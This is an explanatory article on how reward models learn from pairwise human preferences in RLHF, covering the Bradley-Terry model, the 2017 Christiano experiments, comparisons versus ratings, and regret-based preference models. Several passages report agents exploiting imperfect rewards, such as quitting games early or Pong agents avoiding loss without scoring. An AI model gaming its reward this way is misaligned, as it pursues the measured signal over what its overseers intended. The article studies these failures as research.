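# Pairwise preference feedback for reward models: what it captures and what it leaves out

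## What is pairwise preference feedback, and how does a reward model learn from it?

Pairwise preference feedback is a kind of training data for machine learning. A person looks at two pieces of behaviour, such as two short videos of a robot or two answers from a chatbot, and says which is better. A program can use many such judgements to estimate a reward model, a function that gives any piece of behaviour a numerical score. That score is then used to train the system that produced the behaviour. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The public mostly learned of it through ChatGPT, but researchers developed it earlier on simulated robots and video games, and the underlying statistics date back to the 1920s.

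Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number that is higher when things go better. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule that maps situations to actions. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as its running example. The situation is the image on the screen, the action is one of a fixed set of moves, and the reward is the game's score. A trajectory is a sequence of observations and actions. An episode is a complete run, and a segment is a short stretch of a trajectory.

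Unlike a video game, scrambling an egg has no built-in score, so someone training a robot to do it has to write the reward as a function of what the robot's sensors register. Hand-written rewards easily go wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists known failures, including agents that quit a game early to avoid negative points. Pairwise feedback is a way around the problem for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it.

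### The training loop

The version that most later work builds on comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. It runs as follows:

1. The policy acts in its environment and produces trajectories.
2. The software picks two segments, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and shows them to a person as movie clips.
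3. The person chooses the better clip, or answers "tie" or "can't tell". The average answer took 3 to 5 seconds.
4. A supervised learning step fits the reward model, a neural network, to all the comparisons so far.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.

All of this happens at once, and the person keeps judging clips as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues instead used only comparisons from the beginning of training, the reward model captured just part of the task and the policy exploited what it missed. On Pong, for instance, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

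The team's method of choosing pairs has less support. They trained an ensemble of reward networks (three by default) and sent people the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. They described this as a crude approximation to asking the most informative question, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

In a language model, the prompt is the situation, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and a full response corresponds to an episode. The judge reads two complete responses to the same prompt, so the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives one reward to the whole response, whereas the 2017 model gave one to every time step. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first teach a language model to answer questions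 by imitation. They then fit a reward model, usually starting from that same language model, to preferences between responses, and finally run reinforcement learning against the reward model.

### From choices to rewards

Judges don't give numerical scores, so step 4 needs an assumption that connects hidden rewards to visible choices. Suppose that a judge's impression of each clip is the clip's reward plus some random error, and that the judge picks the clip with the higher impression. The error will often make the judge pick the lower-reward clip when the two rewards are close, but rarely when they are far apart. The shape of the error distribution determines how quickly these reversals become rarer as the gap grows. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) explains that errors with a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell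 curve) lead to the Bradley-Terry model, which nearly everyone uses.

Write r for the reward of a single step and R(A) for the sum of r over all the steps in clip A. The Bradley-Terry probability that a judge prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp R(A) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward, so it depends only on that difference. Because R sums the rewards for each step, a judgment of a whole clip can train the network to score single steps. In the robot tasks a clip covered 15 to 60 steps. One answer is not enough to identify which step was the good one, but over many overlapping comparisons some step rewards fit the answers better than others. The sum has no discounting, which assumes that the judge does not care when in the clip something happens.

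Fitting means choosing the network's parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. In practice the software minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −[μ(A) log P(A over B) + μ(B) log P(B over A)]

where μ is the recorded answer: μ(A) = 1 and μ(B) = 0 if the judge chose A, and the reverse for B. The total loss is the sum over all comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies this as maximum-likelihood estimation of a binary logit, a workhorse of economics for analysing choices between two options. It also points out that the fitted function approximates human preferences, since nobody observes a ground-truth reward to compare it with.

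Some numbers make the curve concrete (losses use natural logarithms).

| Reward gap | Probability of choosing the higher-scored clip | Loss if the judge chooses it | Loss if the judge chooses the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 5.007 |

As the last column shows, a careless click on an obvious pair produces a large loss, and the fit will distort other rewards to reduce it. People do misclick, even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Under that assumption, the probability for a gap of 5 falls from 99.3% to about 94%, and no gap can push it above 95%. The loss from a wrong click at a gap of 5 falls from about 5.0 to 2.9.

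### Constants, ties and "can't tell"

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the model's predictions, because the formula uses only the difference R(A) − R(B). If two clips have rewards of 1 and 0, the model predicts a 73% chance that the first is preferred, and it predicts the same for rewards of 101 and 100. In the per-step version, adding c to each step's reward adds k × c to both clips if both have k steps, so the difference is again unchanged. So no number of comparisons can determine where zero lies. Doubling every reward does change the prediction, from 73% to 88%. For language models, the added amount can differ between prompts, because it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

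Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by normalising the predicted rewards to an average of zero before training the policy. If all episodes have the same length, the constant doesn't affect the policy either, because it changes every episode's total by the same amount. If lengths vary, a positive constant rewards the agent for prolonging the episode, and a negative one rewards it for ending the episode quickly. The 2017 experiments avoided this problem because the researchers had removed variable-length episodes for another reason. The moment an episode ends, such as when a robot falls over, reveals information about the task that was supposed to come only from people.

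Instead of choosing a clip, contractors were told to answer "tie" if the two looked about the same and "can't tell" if they were confusing or hard to evaluate. In a pendulum-balancing task, contractors were told to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" where it had swung out of view. A tie goes into the data as half a vote for each clip, μ(A) = μ(B) = ½, so the loss is lowest when the model gives both clips the same reward. *RENEW* (2026) still uses this convention, with labels of 0, 1 and 0.5. "Can't tell" answers are left out of the database. The team observed that ties between Atari clips in which neither side scores are informative, provided there aren't too many of them.

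Only some interfaces let judges declare a tie. Lambert notes that the chatbot comparison site Arena does, while an eight-point scale used in some early language-model work forced judges to lean toward one response.

### What the 2017 experiments achieved

Christiano and colleagues first took tasks that already had a reward, hid it from the agent, and used it only to grade the outcome. They compared the results with those from ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward and from a synthetic judge, a program that always picks the clip with more true reward.

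On eight simulated robotics tasks, people answered 700 queries per task. The team reported that training with 700 labels nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight tasks. Training with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier to behaviour that high reward usually follows. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot. There, human labels did clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

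The Atari games were harder, though most agents improved substantially with 5,500 human queries on each of seven games. The agent trained on human feedback beat the ordinary baseline on the racing game Enduro, where people rewarded any progress towards passing a car. On Qbert, the agent did not get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On most games, human labels worked about as well as a set of synthetic labels 40% smaller.

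In the best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, although no reward function for backflips existed. It learned from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to give. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an agent playing the driving game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300.

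These results come from small experiments. Every curve for human feedback is a single run, while the other curves average three or five runs. One of the researchers provided the judgements for two of the robot tasks, and the team provided them for the backflip and the other new behaviours. The experiments did establish how much the feedback cost. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the team estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, close to the $25 of computing that an Atari run needed.

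### Where the method came from

The idea of inferring a scale from choices between pairs is much older than reward models. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed his law of comparative judgment, which treats each judgment as a noisy impression and infers scale values from how often people choose one item over another. He assumed the noise was normally distributed, which gives the probit model, a close relative of the logistic model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model for paired comparisons in 1952. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived choice rules of the same form from the axiom that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available. Chess uses the same arithmetic to predict who will win from the gap between two players' Elo ratings.

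Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern approach in reinforcement learning to two groups who arrived at it independently in 2011. One group, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, described it in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011). A robot demonstrated a policy, an expert ranked it against others, and the robot used an estimate fitted to the rankings to build its next candidates. The motivation came from swarm robotics, where the goal is defined for the whole swarm and nobody knows what to reward in a single robot. Their follow-up, *APRIL* (2012), chose its demonstrations more carefully and learned competent policies for two small test problems from a couple of dozen rankings.

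Those experts had to watch whole trajectories. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli instead asked about pairs of short snippets, typically ten steps long, that began in the same state. Their method assumed Thurstone's normal noise and inferred the expert's target policy directly, without a reward model. The "expert" in their experiments was a program. The 2017 work added scale, with neural networks for both the reward and the policy, real people who were not experts, and clips that could start anywhere.

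Language model developers then adopted the format, which has stayed in use as some of the methods around it have changed. Direct preference optimization, which appeared in 2023, trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, but still assumes that differences in reward explain choices. According to Lambert, the main innovation in this stage of training by 2026 was in reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Pairs are still used where no such check exists, and they also have new uses. *RENEW* uses them to fit a learned simulator of the environment rather than a reward.

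### Ordinal and cardinal feedback

A pairwise choice is ordinal feedback. It records which of two items is better but not by how much, so "A is slightly better" and "A is far better" both count as a vote for A. Cardinal feedback uses numbers to measure how much better one item is than another. A rating from 1 to 5 is cardinal only if the step from 2 to 3 means as much to the judge as the step from 4 to 5. Lambert calls the choice between rankings and ratings the largest decision in collecting preference data, and reports that common practice is to train on rankings and keep any ratings as extra information. Even ratings on the eight-point scale mentioned above became binary labels before they reached the reward model.

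A reward model learns from choices between responses, but it outputs numerical scores. The policy trains on the distances between those scores, although no judge reported a distance. The distances come from the logistic curve and from how consistently people chose one response over the other.

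## Why ask people to compare instead of score?

The argument for comparisons is based on how people behave. It is that people can judge behaviour they couldn't produce, that comparing is quick, and that a comparison cancels out differences in how people use number scales, both from person to person and over time. In principle, scores would give a reward model more information. Someone who scores one clip 8 and another 3 shows which is better and by how much, while a choice between the clips shows only which is better.

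### Recognising without demonstrating

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but may not be able to demonstrate it. For example, it's hard to show a robot how to move when it has many joints and a body unlike a human's. Lambert makes a similar point about language models in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, where he says that people and AI judges find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

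This is a good reason to ask for judgements instead of demonstrations, but it doesn't favour comparisons over scores. A person who recognises a good backflip could also give it 7 out of 10.

### Generous and strict judges

Suppose clip A deserves a 4 and clip B deserves a 5. If a generous judge who adds 2 to every score rates A, and a strict judge who subtracts 1 rates B, A gets a 6 and B gets a 4. The worse clip ends up with the higher score, although either judge would have chosen B if shown both.

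A judge's personal offset cancels in a comparison, just as a constant added to every reward does. Even if the offset drifts over an afternoon, it still cancels as long as it's the same for both items in a pair.

Comparing two items cancels a judge's offset, but it doesn't fully correct for judges who also squeeze their impressions into a narrow range. Squeezing shrinks the difference between two items without reversing it, so a comparison keeps the order, but such a judge looks noisier than the others in a Bradley-Terry fit. A developer can also remove an offset without comparisons by subtracting each judge's average score, provided that each judge has scored enough items of similar overall quality. This works for a constant offset but not for one that drifts.

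The evidence that judges score differently from one another and change their standards over time is more limited than one might expect. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) lists inflated, conservative and time-varying scoring among the known problems of numerical judgements, but doesn't measure them separately. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people and GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the same chatbot responses from 1 to 7. People gave a large share of them a 7, while the model did so less than 5% of the time. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), the software merges the lowest rating classes and adds new ones at the top as the agent improves, to follow the way people adjust their standards.

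### Accuracy and speed

In theory, comparisons can't be more informative than scores, because anyone who has the scores can sort them to recover the comparisons, and processing data can't add information to it (the data processing inequality). Shah and colleagues tested whether this holds for people by giving seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers per task. They randomly assigned each worker either to type in a number for every item or to see the items in pairs and pick the one with the larger number. They then converted the typed numbers into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error.

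| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scores converted | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting misspelled words | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
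| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so "error" there means the share of answers that disagreed with each other.

Comparing produced fewer errors on every task. Differences between generous and strict workers can't explain this, because each conversion used consecutive answers from the same worker, which cancelled any constant offset. Shah and colleagues' explanation is that people don't compare two items by scoring each one and subtracting. If comparing is a different mental process, the data processing inequality doesn't apply.

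Workers also finished the comparison version sooner. But these times are for a whole task, and grouping items into pairs can reduce the number of answers, so we can't tell from them how long one answer takes. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) counted individual answers and found that comparisons took longer. Twenty people trained simulated robots for 30 minutes by comparing pairs of short clips and for 30 minutes by rating single clips as good or bad, in random order. They averaged 14 ratings per minute but only 8.7 comparisons. The gap was widest on Cheetah, a running robot, where the two clips often looked very similar. In a questionnaire, participants said rating was less demanding and less discouraging, though they liked the two methods equally.

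A comparison requires watching two clips, and comparing was slightly faster per clip watched. The scale also matters. Shah's workers had to type a number for a distance or the frequency of a note, while White's participants chose between two labels. Comparing seems to be quicker than giving a precise number and slower than giving a coarse grade.

### When scoring gives the better estimate

Each comparison supplies only one bit, so even error-prone scores might estimate quality better overall. Shah and colleagues worked out when this happens, given the same number of answers in each format. In their model, a score is the item's true quality plus noise with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison depends on the difference between two qualities plus noise with standard deviation σ_o, as in Thurstone's model. With d items and n answers, the average squared error per item from scoring is

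σ_c² × d / n

The worst-case error from comparing also scales with d/n, so neither the number of items nor the number of answers affects which format wins. Comparing wins if

c × σ_o² < σ_c²

where c depends on how widely the qualities are spread relative to the comparison noise. The follow-up, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), states the condition in the same terms. The bounds on c from 2014 are very loose, with the upper bound at least 400,000 times the lower one, so a worked example is more useful.

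Suppose we have a budget of 100 answers to estimate the gap in quality between two items. Let σ_o = 1 and σ_c = 2, so scoring is twice as noisy as comparing. If we collect 50 scores per item, the standard error of the estimated gap is √(4/50 + 4/50) = 0.4, however large the gap is.

- If the true gap is 1, the better item wins about 84% of comparisons, and 100 comparisons estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.15. Comparing wins easily.
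- If the true gap is 3, the better item wins 99.87% of comparisons. There is an 87% chance that it wins all 100, and a gap of 5 or 10 would produce the same clean sweep. The scores still give the gap to within about 0.4, so scoring wins despite the extra noise.

Adding items of intermediate quality makes estimates from comparisons more precise. Someone who adds two such items and spreads the 100 comparisons over the three neighbouring pairs can estimate the full gap of 3 with a standard error of about 0.45. The choice of pairs therefore matters a lot. In Shah and colleagues' analysis, the bound on total error grows with the square of the number of items when comparisons are well spread, but with the cube when only one compared pair connects two halves of the set.

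They also estimated the true values in three of the Mechanical Turk tasks from five workers at a time, this time keeping the scores as numbers. For city distances, comparisons had about half the squared error of scores (0.168 against 0.330). Comparisons also had slightly less error for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). Scores had less error for misspelled words (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference was far smaller than the variation between samples of workers. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

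Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few comparisons and a few scores on items with known values, measuring the noise in each, and then choosing a format. That's difficult for chatbot responses because nobody knows their true quality.

### The 2017 test with perfect scores

Christiano and colleagues said they used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They gave no data for this, but they did test how the feedback format affects reward model fitting. In one version of their experiment, they trained the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward, supplied by a program, by minimising squared error. They compared this with the usual method, which trained the reward model on comparisons made by a program.

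On the simulated robot tasks, with 700 labels per run, fitting comparisons worked much better than fitting the true scores. On Atari, with 5,500 labels, the two methods often performed very differently on the same game, but neither consistently beat the other.

The advantage of comparisons is surprising, since the true scores contained strictly more information. The researchers' likely explanation is that rewards on the robot tasks vary a lot in size, which makes them hard to fit by squared error. A prediction that is 10% off adds 100 to the loss if a clip's true total is 100, but only 0.01 if the total is 1, so the fit concentrates on the largest rewards. Predicting comparisons reduces this problem. It didn't arise on Atari, where the team had clipped the rewards and the model effectively predicted only their sign. They couldn't clip rewards on the robot tasks, because the relative sizes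 of those rewards matter for learning.

This experiment shows a problem with fitting raw rewards by squared error, which a different loss or a rescaling of the rewards might also have fixed. It is not evidence about how well people score, because the scores came from a program with access to the true reward, not from people, who can get tired, change their standards or misjudge a clip.

### HelpSteer2-Preference

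*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most closely matched comparison of ratings and preferences from human judges. The team, mostly at NVIDIA, argued that no public dataset allowed a fair comparison because ratings and preferences came from different prompts and responses, so they collected both on the same ones.

Annotators read a prompt and two responses and rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and wrote why. They couldn't declare a tie, though they could reject both responses as invalid. Three to five people judged most pairs.

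The annotators often disagreed. Their raw preferences had a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team then kept the three most similar answers for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart, and removed the 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs and raised kappa to 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the earlier helpfulness ratings. Because the filtering removed disagreements, the higher kappa doesn't establish that people compare more consistently than they rate.

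The preferences mostly matched the ratings. Their correlation with the difference in helpfulness ratings was 0.90, which may be partly because annotators had just given those ratings. But comparisons also picked up finer differences. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, one was still preferred overall 45.5% of the time.

Wang and colleagues trained several kinds of reward model on this data, all starting from the language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

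- Regression models predict the ratings by minimising squared error.
- Regular Bradley-Terry models learn only which response won.
- Margin models subtract the stated strength m (1, 2 or 3) from the reward gap inside the logistic function, which pushes the model to put a larger gap between responses when the preference is stronger.
- Scaled models multiply the usual loss by m, so a "much better" counts like three ordinary votes.
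- Justifier models write out a comparison of the two responses and then name the better one.

The test was RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A model's score is its accuracy at picking the better one, averaged over four categories.

| Reward model | Human data used | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, all five qualities | Ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | Ratings | 93.0 |
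| Regular Bradley-Terry | Choices | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | Choices and strength | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | Choices and strength | 92.7 |
| Regular, started from regression | Ratings and choices | 92.7 |
| Margin, started from regression | Ratings, choices and strength | 93.0 |
| Scaled, started from regression | Ratings, choices and strength | 93.7 |
| Justifier, full explanations | Choices and written reasons | 88.1 |
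| Justifier, choice only | Choices | 90.0 |

The best rating-based and comparison-based models are 0.3 points apart, or about nine of the 2,985 prompts if every prompt counted equally. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the training method uses all the information annotators gave. Binary choices alone did 1.5 points worse than ratings. Further training on binary choices did not improve a model already trained on helpfulness ratings, but further training on choices weighted by strength of preference did. Pushing the model's weights further in the direction that this second round of training had moved them then raised the score from 93.7 to 94.1.

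This is fairly strong evidence that reward models for language don't need comparisons, though it covers one dataset and one base model. RewardBench only tests whether a model puts two responses in the right order, and the regression models did well on it without being trained on pairs.

### When ratings and comparisons conflict

Bansal and colleagues found much less agreement. They took 500 pairs of chatbot responses, converted people's 1-to-7 ratings into comparisons, and checked these against direct comparisons of the same pairs. The two methods disagreed about 59% of the time.

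Thirteen people gave the ratings and another thirteen gave the comparisons, so the headline number doesn't show individuals contradicting themselves. In 45% of all pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The formats gave opposite winners in only 14%.

People also disagree with each other when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". By the same rule, agreement between ratings and comparisons is about 63%. The two figures average over different numbers of people, but their similarity suggests that much of the conflict between the two formats is ordinary disagreement between judges, some of which can come from differing values.

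The format itself does seem to have some effect. When GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both the ratings and the comparisons, the two still disagreed on 58% of 42,000 pairs, again mostly because of ties. When annotators scored two responses side by side, the resulting order differed from that of separately collected ratings 58% of the time. In one example, the people comparing preferred a response for being dense and found the other dull, while the people rating marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

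Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each prompt, a language model generated 64 responses and the reward model picked one. Human judges then evaluated the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. When the judges compared answers directly, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained one raised it by 5.3. When they rated each answer separately, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained one. The comparison-trained model had a large advantage only when the judges also made comparisons, so a study that tests both formats by asking for preferences may be biased towards comparisons.

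### Learning from ratings

Ratings have also worked in control tasks, where Christiano and colleagues had most doubted them. White and colleagues' method scales each clip's predicted reward to between 0 and 1 and divides that range into rating classes. It sets the boundaries so that the share of clips in each class matches the share the rater put there. If a strict rater calls few clips good, the "good" class is smaller, so the method can handle a constant offset in someone's ratings without comparisons.

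In their study, seven people trained Cheetah and seven trained a swimming robot. For the same amount of human time, agents trained on ratings did about as well as agents trained on comparisons, or better. The evidence that they did better is weak, because one Cheetah agent trained on ratings failed badly and the clearest advantage appears when the researchers keep only the three best participants per task. When one of the researchers did the rating, scales with three to seven classes worked better on Cheetah than scales with two or eight.

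Kharyal and colleagues' 2026 method, R4, uses the order of the ratings but not the distances between them. It takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and trains the reward model to make that ranking match the ratings. A "good" clip must get a higher predicted reward than a "neutral" one, but the size of the gap doesn't matter. In simulated robot tasks, R4 matched or beat earlier methods based on ratings and on preferences, and with real people's ratings on two tasks, it beat White and colleagues' method. Its theoretical guarantees assume that raters never put a better clip in a lower class. A rater whose standards rise during a session would break that assumption, a problem that comparisons were meant to avoid.

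## How much behaviour should one comparison cover?

A judge can compare two single moments, two short clips or two complete runs. Longer items give the judge more context, but they take more time to watch and make it harder to infer which steps led to the judge's preference. Work on robots and games mostly uses short clips, while work on language models mostly uses whole responses.

### Frames, clips and full runs

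Christiano and colleagues tried the smallest possible unit on their simulated robots by shortening each clip to a single time step, so each answer covered less behaviour. The results were much worse, and the team concluded that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to make up for it. Human confusion over still frames can't have been the problem, because a program with access to the true reward gave the answers.

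In general, a longer clip taught the reward model more than a shorter one, but less per frame. The team chose the length based on how long people took to answer. People needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, so cutting a clip further saved little time. With longer clips, judging time grew roughly linearly with length. The team aimed for the shortest clips in this linear range, and used 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds (25 steps) for Atari.

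Longer Atari clips were often easier to compare, because a single frame gives little context. Contractors still had to play each game for five minutes before judging its clips, since it's hard to tell what a game is about from a second or two of play.

Akrour and colleagues had asked experts to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used clips instead and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long. Clips are therefore quick to judge, but we can't tell from this whether they would have worked better on the same task, because the earlier experiments used much simpler environments and reward models.

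### Which step earned the label?

Suppose two ten-step episodes each show a robot carrying a cup of coffee. Both go well, except that in episode B the robot tilts the cup at step 6. The judge picks A. The reward model now has to give A a higher total than B, but the label contains no mention of step 6. If the fit settles on a gap of 2, the predicted chance of choosing A is 88%, and all of these rewards produce it:

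- Step 6 of B gets −2, and every other step gets 0.
- Every step of B gets −0.2, and every step of A gets 0.
- The opening step of A gets +2, and every other step gets 0.

The loss is the same in all three cases, although only the top line matches what the judge saw. Credit assignment means working out which step deserves blame or praise.

If the other nine steps were exactly the same in both episodes, their rewards would cancel and only step 6 could explain the choice. But two runs usually differ slightly, for example in the angle of the arm or the lighting, and a neural network can assign the reward to any of those differences.

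Shorter clips make it easier to locate what the judge disliked. If the judge rates the first five steps of A and B as equal but prefers A's last five, the fault is probably in steps 6 to 10 of B. This takes two comparisons instead of one, and finding the exact step takes more.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated this trade-off in 30 small grid worlds. A program compared segments of 1 to 20 steps by their total reward, and they checked how often the fitted reward led to a near-optimal policy. For the same number of comparisons, longer segments did better. The rank correlation between segment length and success averaged 0.80 when the program made no errors and 0.51 when its errors followed the logistic curve. The benefit of covering more behaviour evidently outweighed the added difficulty of assigning credit. However,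 the program could judge 20 steps as easily and reliably as one, which a person can't.

### What happens after the clip ends

A short clip also leaves out what happens after it ends. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car nearly crashes but ends up with only a scrape. If we add up only the reward inside each clip, the first clip scores higher, because the scrape lowers the reward in the second and the crash is never counted. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second clip.

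The standard model adds up the reward inside the clip, which researchers call the partial return. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour. To define it, let V(s) be the total reward that an optimal agent would expect to collect from situation s until the end of the task. If actions have predictable results, then

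regret(clip) = V(start) − [R(clip) + V(end)]

where R(clip) is the summed reward, as before. The bracket is the most the agent can still end up with after behaving as it did in the clip. A clip made up only of optimal actions has a regret of 0, and any mistake makes it positive. Both models put their number into the same logistic formula, except that a higher summed reward makes a clip more likely to win and a higher regret makes it less likely.

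Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so V is minus the number of steps remaining. Two clips start ten steps from the goal. The robot takes two steps towards the goal in one clip and two steps away from it in the other.

| | Two steps towards the goal | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | −2 | −2 |
| Value at the start | −10 | −10 |
| Value at the end | −8 | −12 |
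| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The summed rewards are equal, so the standard model predicts a 50% chance that a judge prefers the robot that approaches the goal. The regret model predicts 98%. The same conflict arises in any task that gives reward only at the end, such as chess or football, because most short clips have the same summed reward however well the agent plays.

The summed-reward and regret models of preference conflict mainly because clips are fragments of episodes. The conflict disappears if both items are complete episodes with predictable results and the same starting point. The starting values are then equal and the end values are zero, so the difference in regret is just the difference in summed reward.

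Summed reward and regret can also conflict because of luck. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high summed reward, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. When results are uncertain, Knox and colleagues calculate regret from each action's expected result, so the winner's regret is the same as the loser's. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) adds a third candidate, the change in expected return. This includes the value of the start and end of a clip, but good luck still raises it. In predictable tasks, it's equivalent to regret.

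### What people chose in the delivery task

To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge a delivery van's movements on a 10-by-10 grid. Each move subtracted 1 or 2 points, depending on the road surface. A coin added 1, a roadblock subtracted 1, reaching the destination added 50, and hitting a sheep subtracted 50. The researchers presented the points as dollars and let people drive the van before each judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. After the team dropped people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained.

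The researchers then calculated how well each model predicted those answers, using the cross-entropy loss on answers held out from fitting.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Always 50–50 | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |
| Fitted weights for start value, summed reward and end value | 0.55 |

Regret does better, but people's choices were noisy under either model. A loss of 0.57 means that regret gave the observed answers a geometric average probability of about 56%, compared with 54% for summed reward.

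There is stronger evidence that people look beyond the clip. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed relative to where it began. In the model with fitted weights, the value of the end position counted 94% as much as the reward collected along the way. The value of the starting position counted 53% as much, whereas the regret model assumes 100%. So people seem to consider where a clip leads almost as much as what happens in it, but only partly correct for a good or bad start.

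The difference also affected the policies. Knox and colleagues split the answers into sets of different sizes, fitted a reward function to each set under both models, and calculated the best policy for each function. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often, though its overall advantage wasn't statistically significant at the smallest size.

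The difference between summed reward and regret looks much larger in a test where the researchers removed every pair with a segment that ended early because the van had already finished. On a scale where random driving gets 0 and optimal driving gets 1, the policy learned from summed reward scored −12.7 and the policy learned from regret scored 0.999. The failure of summed reward comes less from how people judge segments than from the unknown zero point of a learned reward. If every segment has three real steps, summed reward can't distinguish a task where each move gives a reward of −1 from one where each move gives +1, and in the second task the best plan is to never deliver anything. Segments that end early fix the zero point, as long as the researcher assumes that nothing is gained or lost after the end. The regret model works without them, because a change in reward that makes endless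 driving optimal also changes which moves count as mistakes.

Knox and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited comparisons of every possible pair, choices based on regret always contain enough information to recover the optimal policies, while choices based on summed reward sometimes don't. But the regret model is much harder to use. It assumes that judges can recognise optimal behaviour, and the value of optimal behaviour has to be re-estimated whenever the candidate reward function changes during fitting. The team approximated those values using policies they had computed in advance. This worked on a grid with six reward features, but they didn't test it with a neural network reward on tasks like the 2017 robot ones.

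### What happens if the wrong model is fitted

Most developers assume that people choose by summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that if people choose by regret instead, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage, not a reward. The optimal advantage is the expected change in total reward from taking a given action instead of the best one, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse action. In the goal example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2, since the robot wastes that step and needs another to come back.

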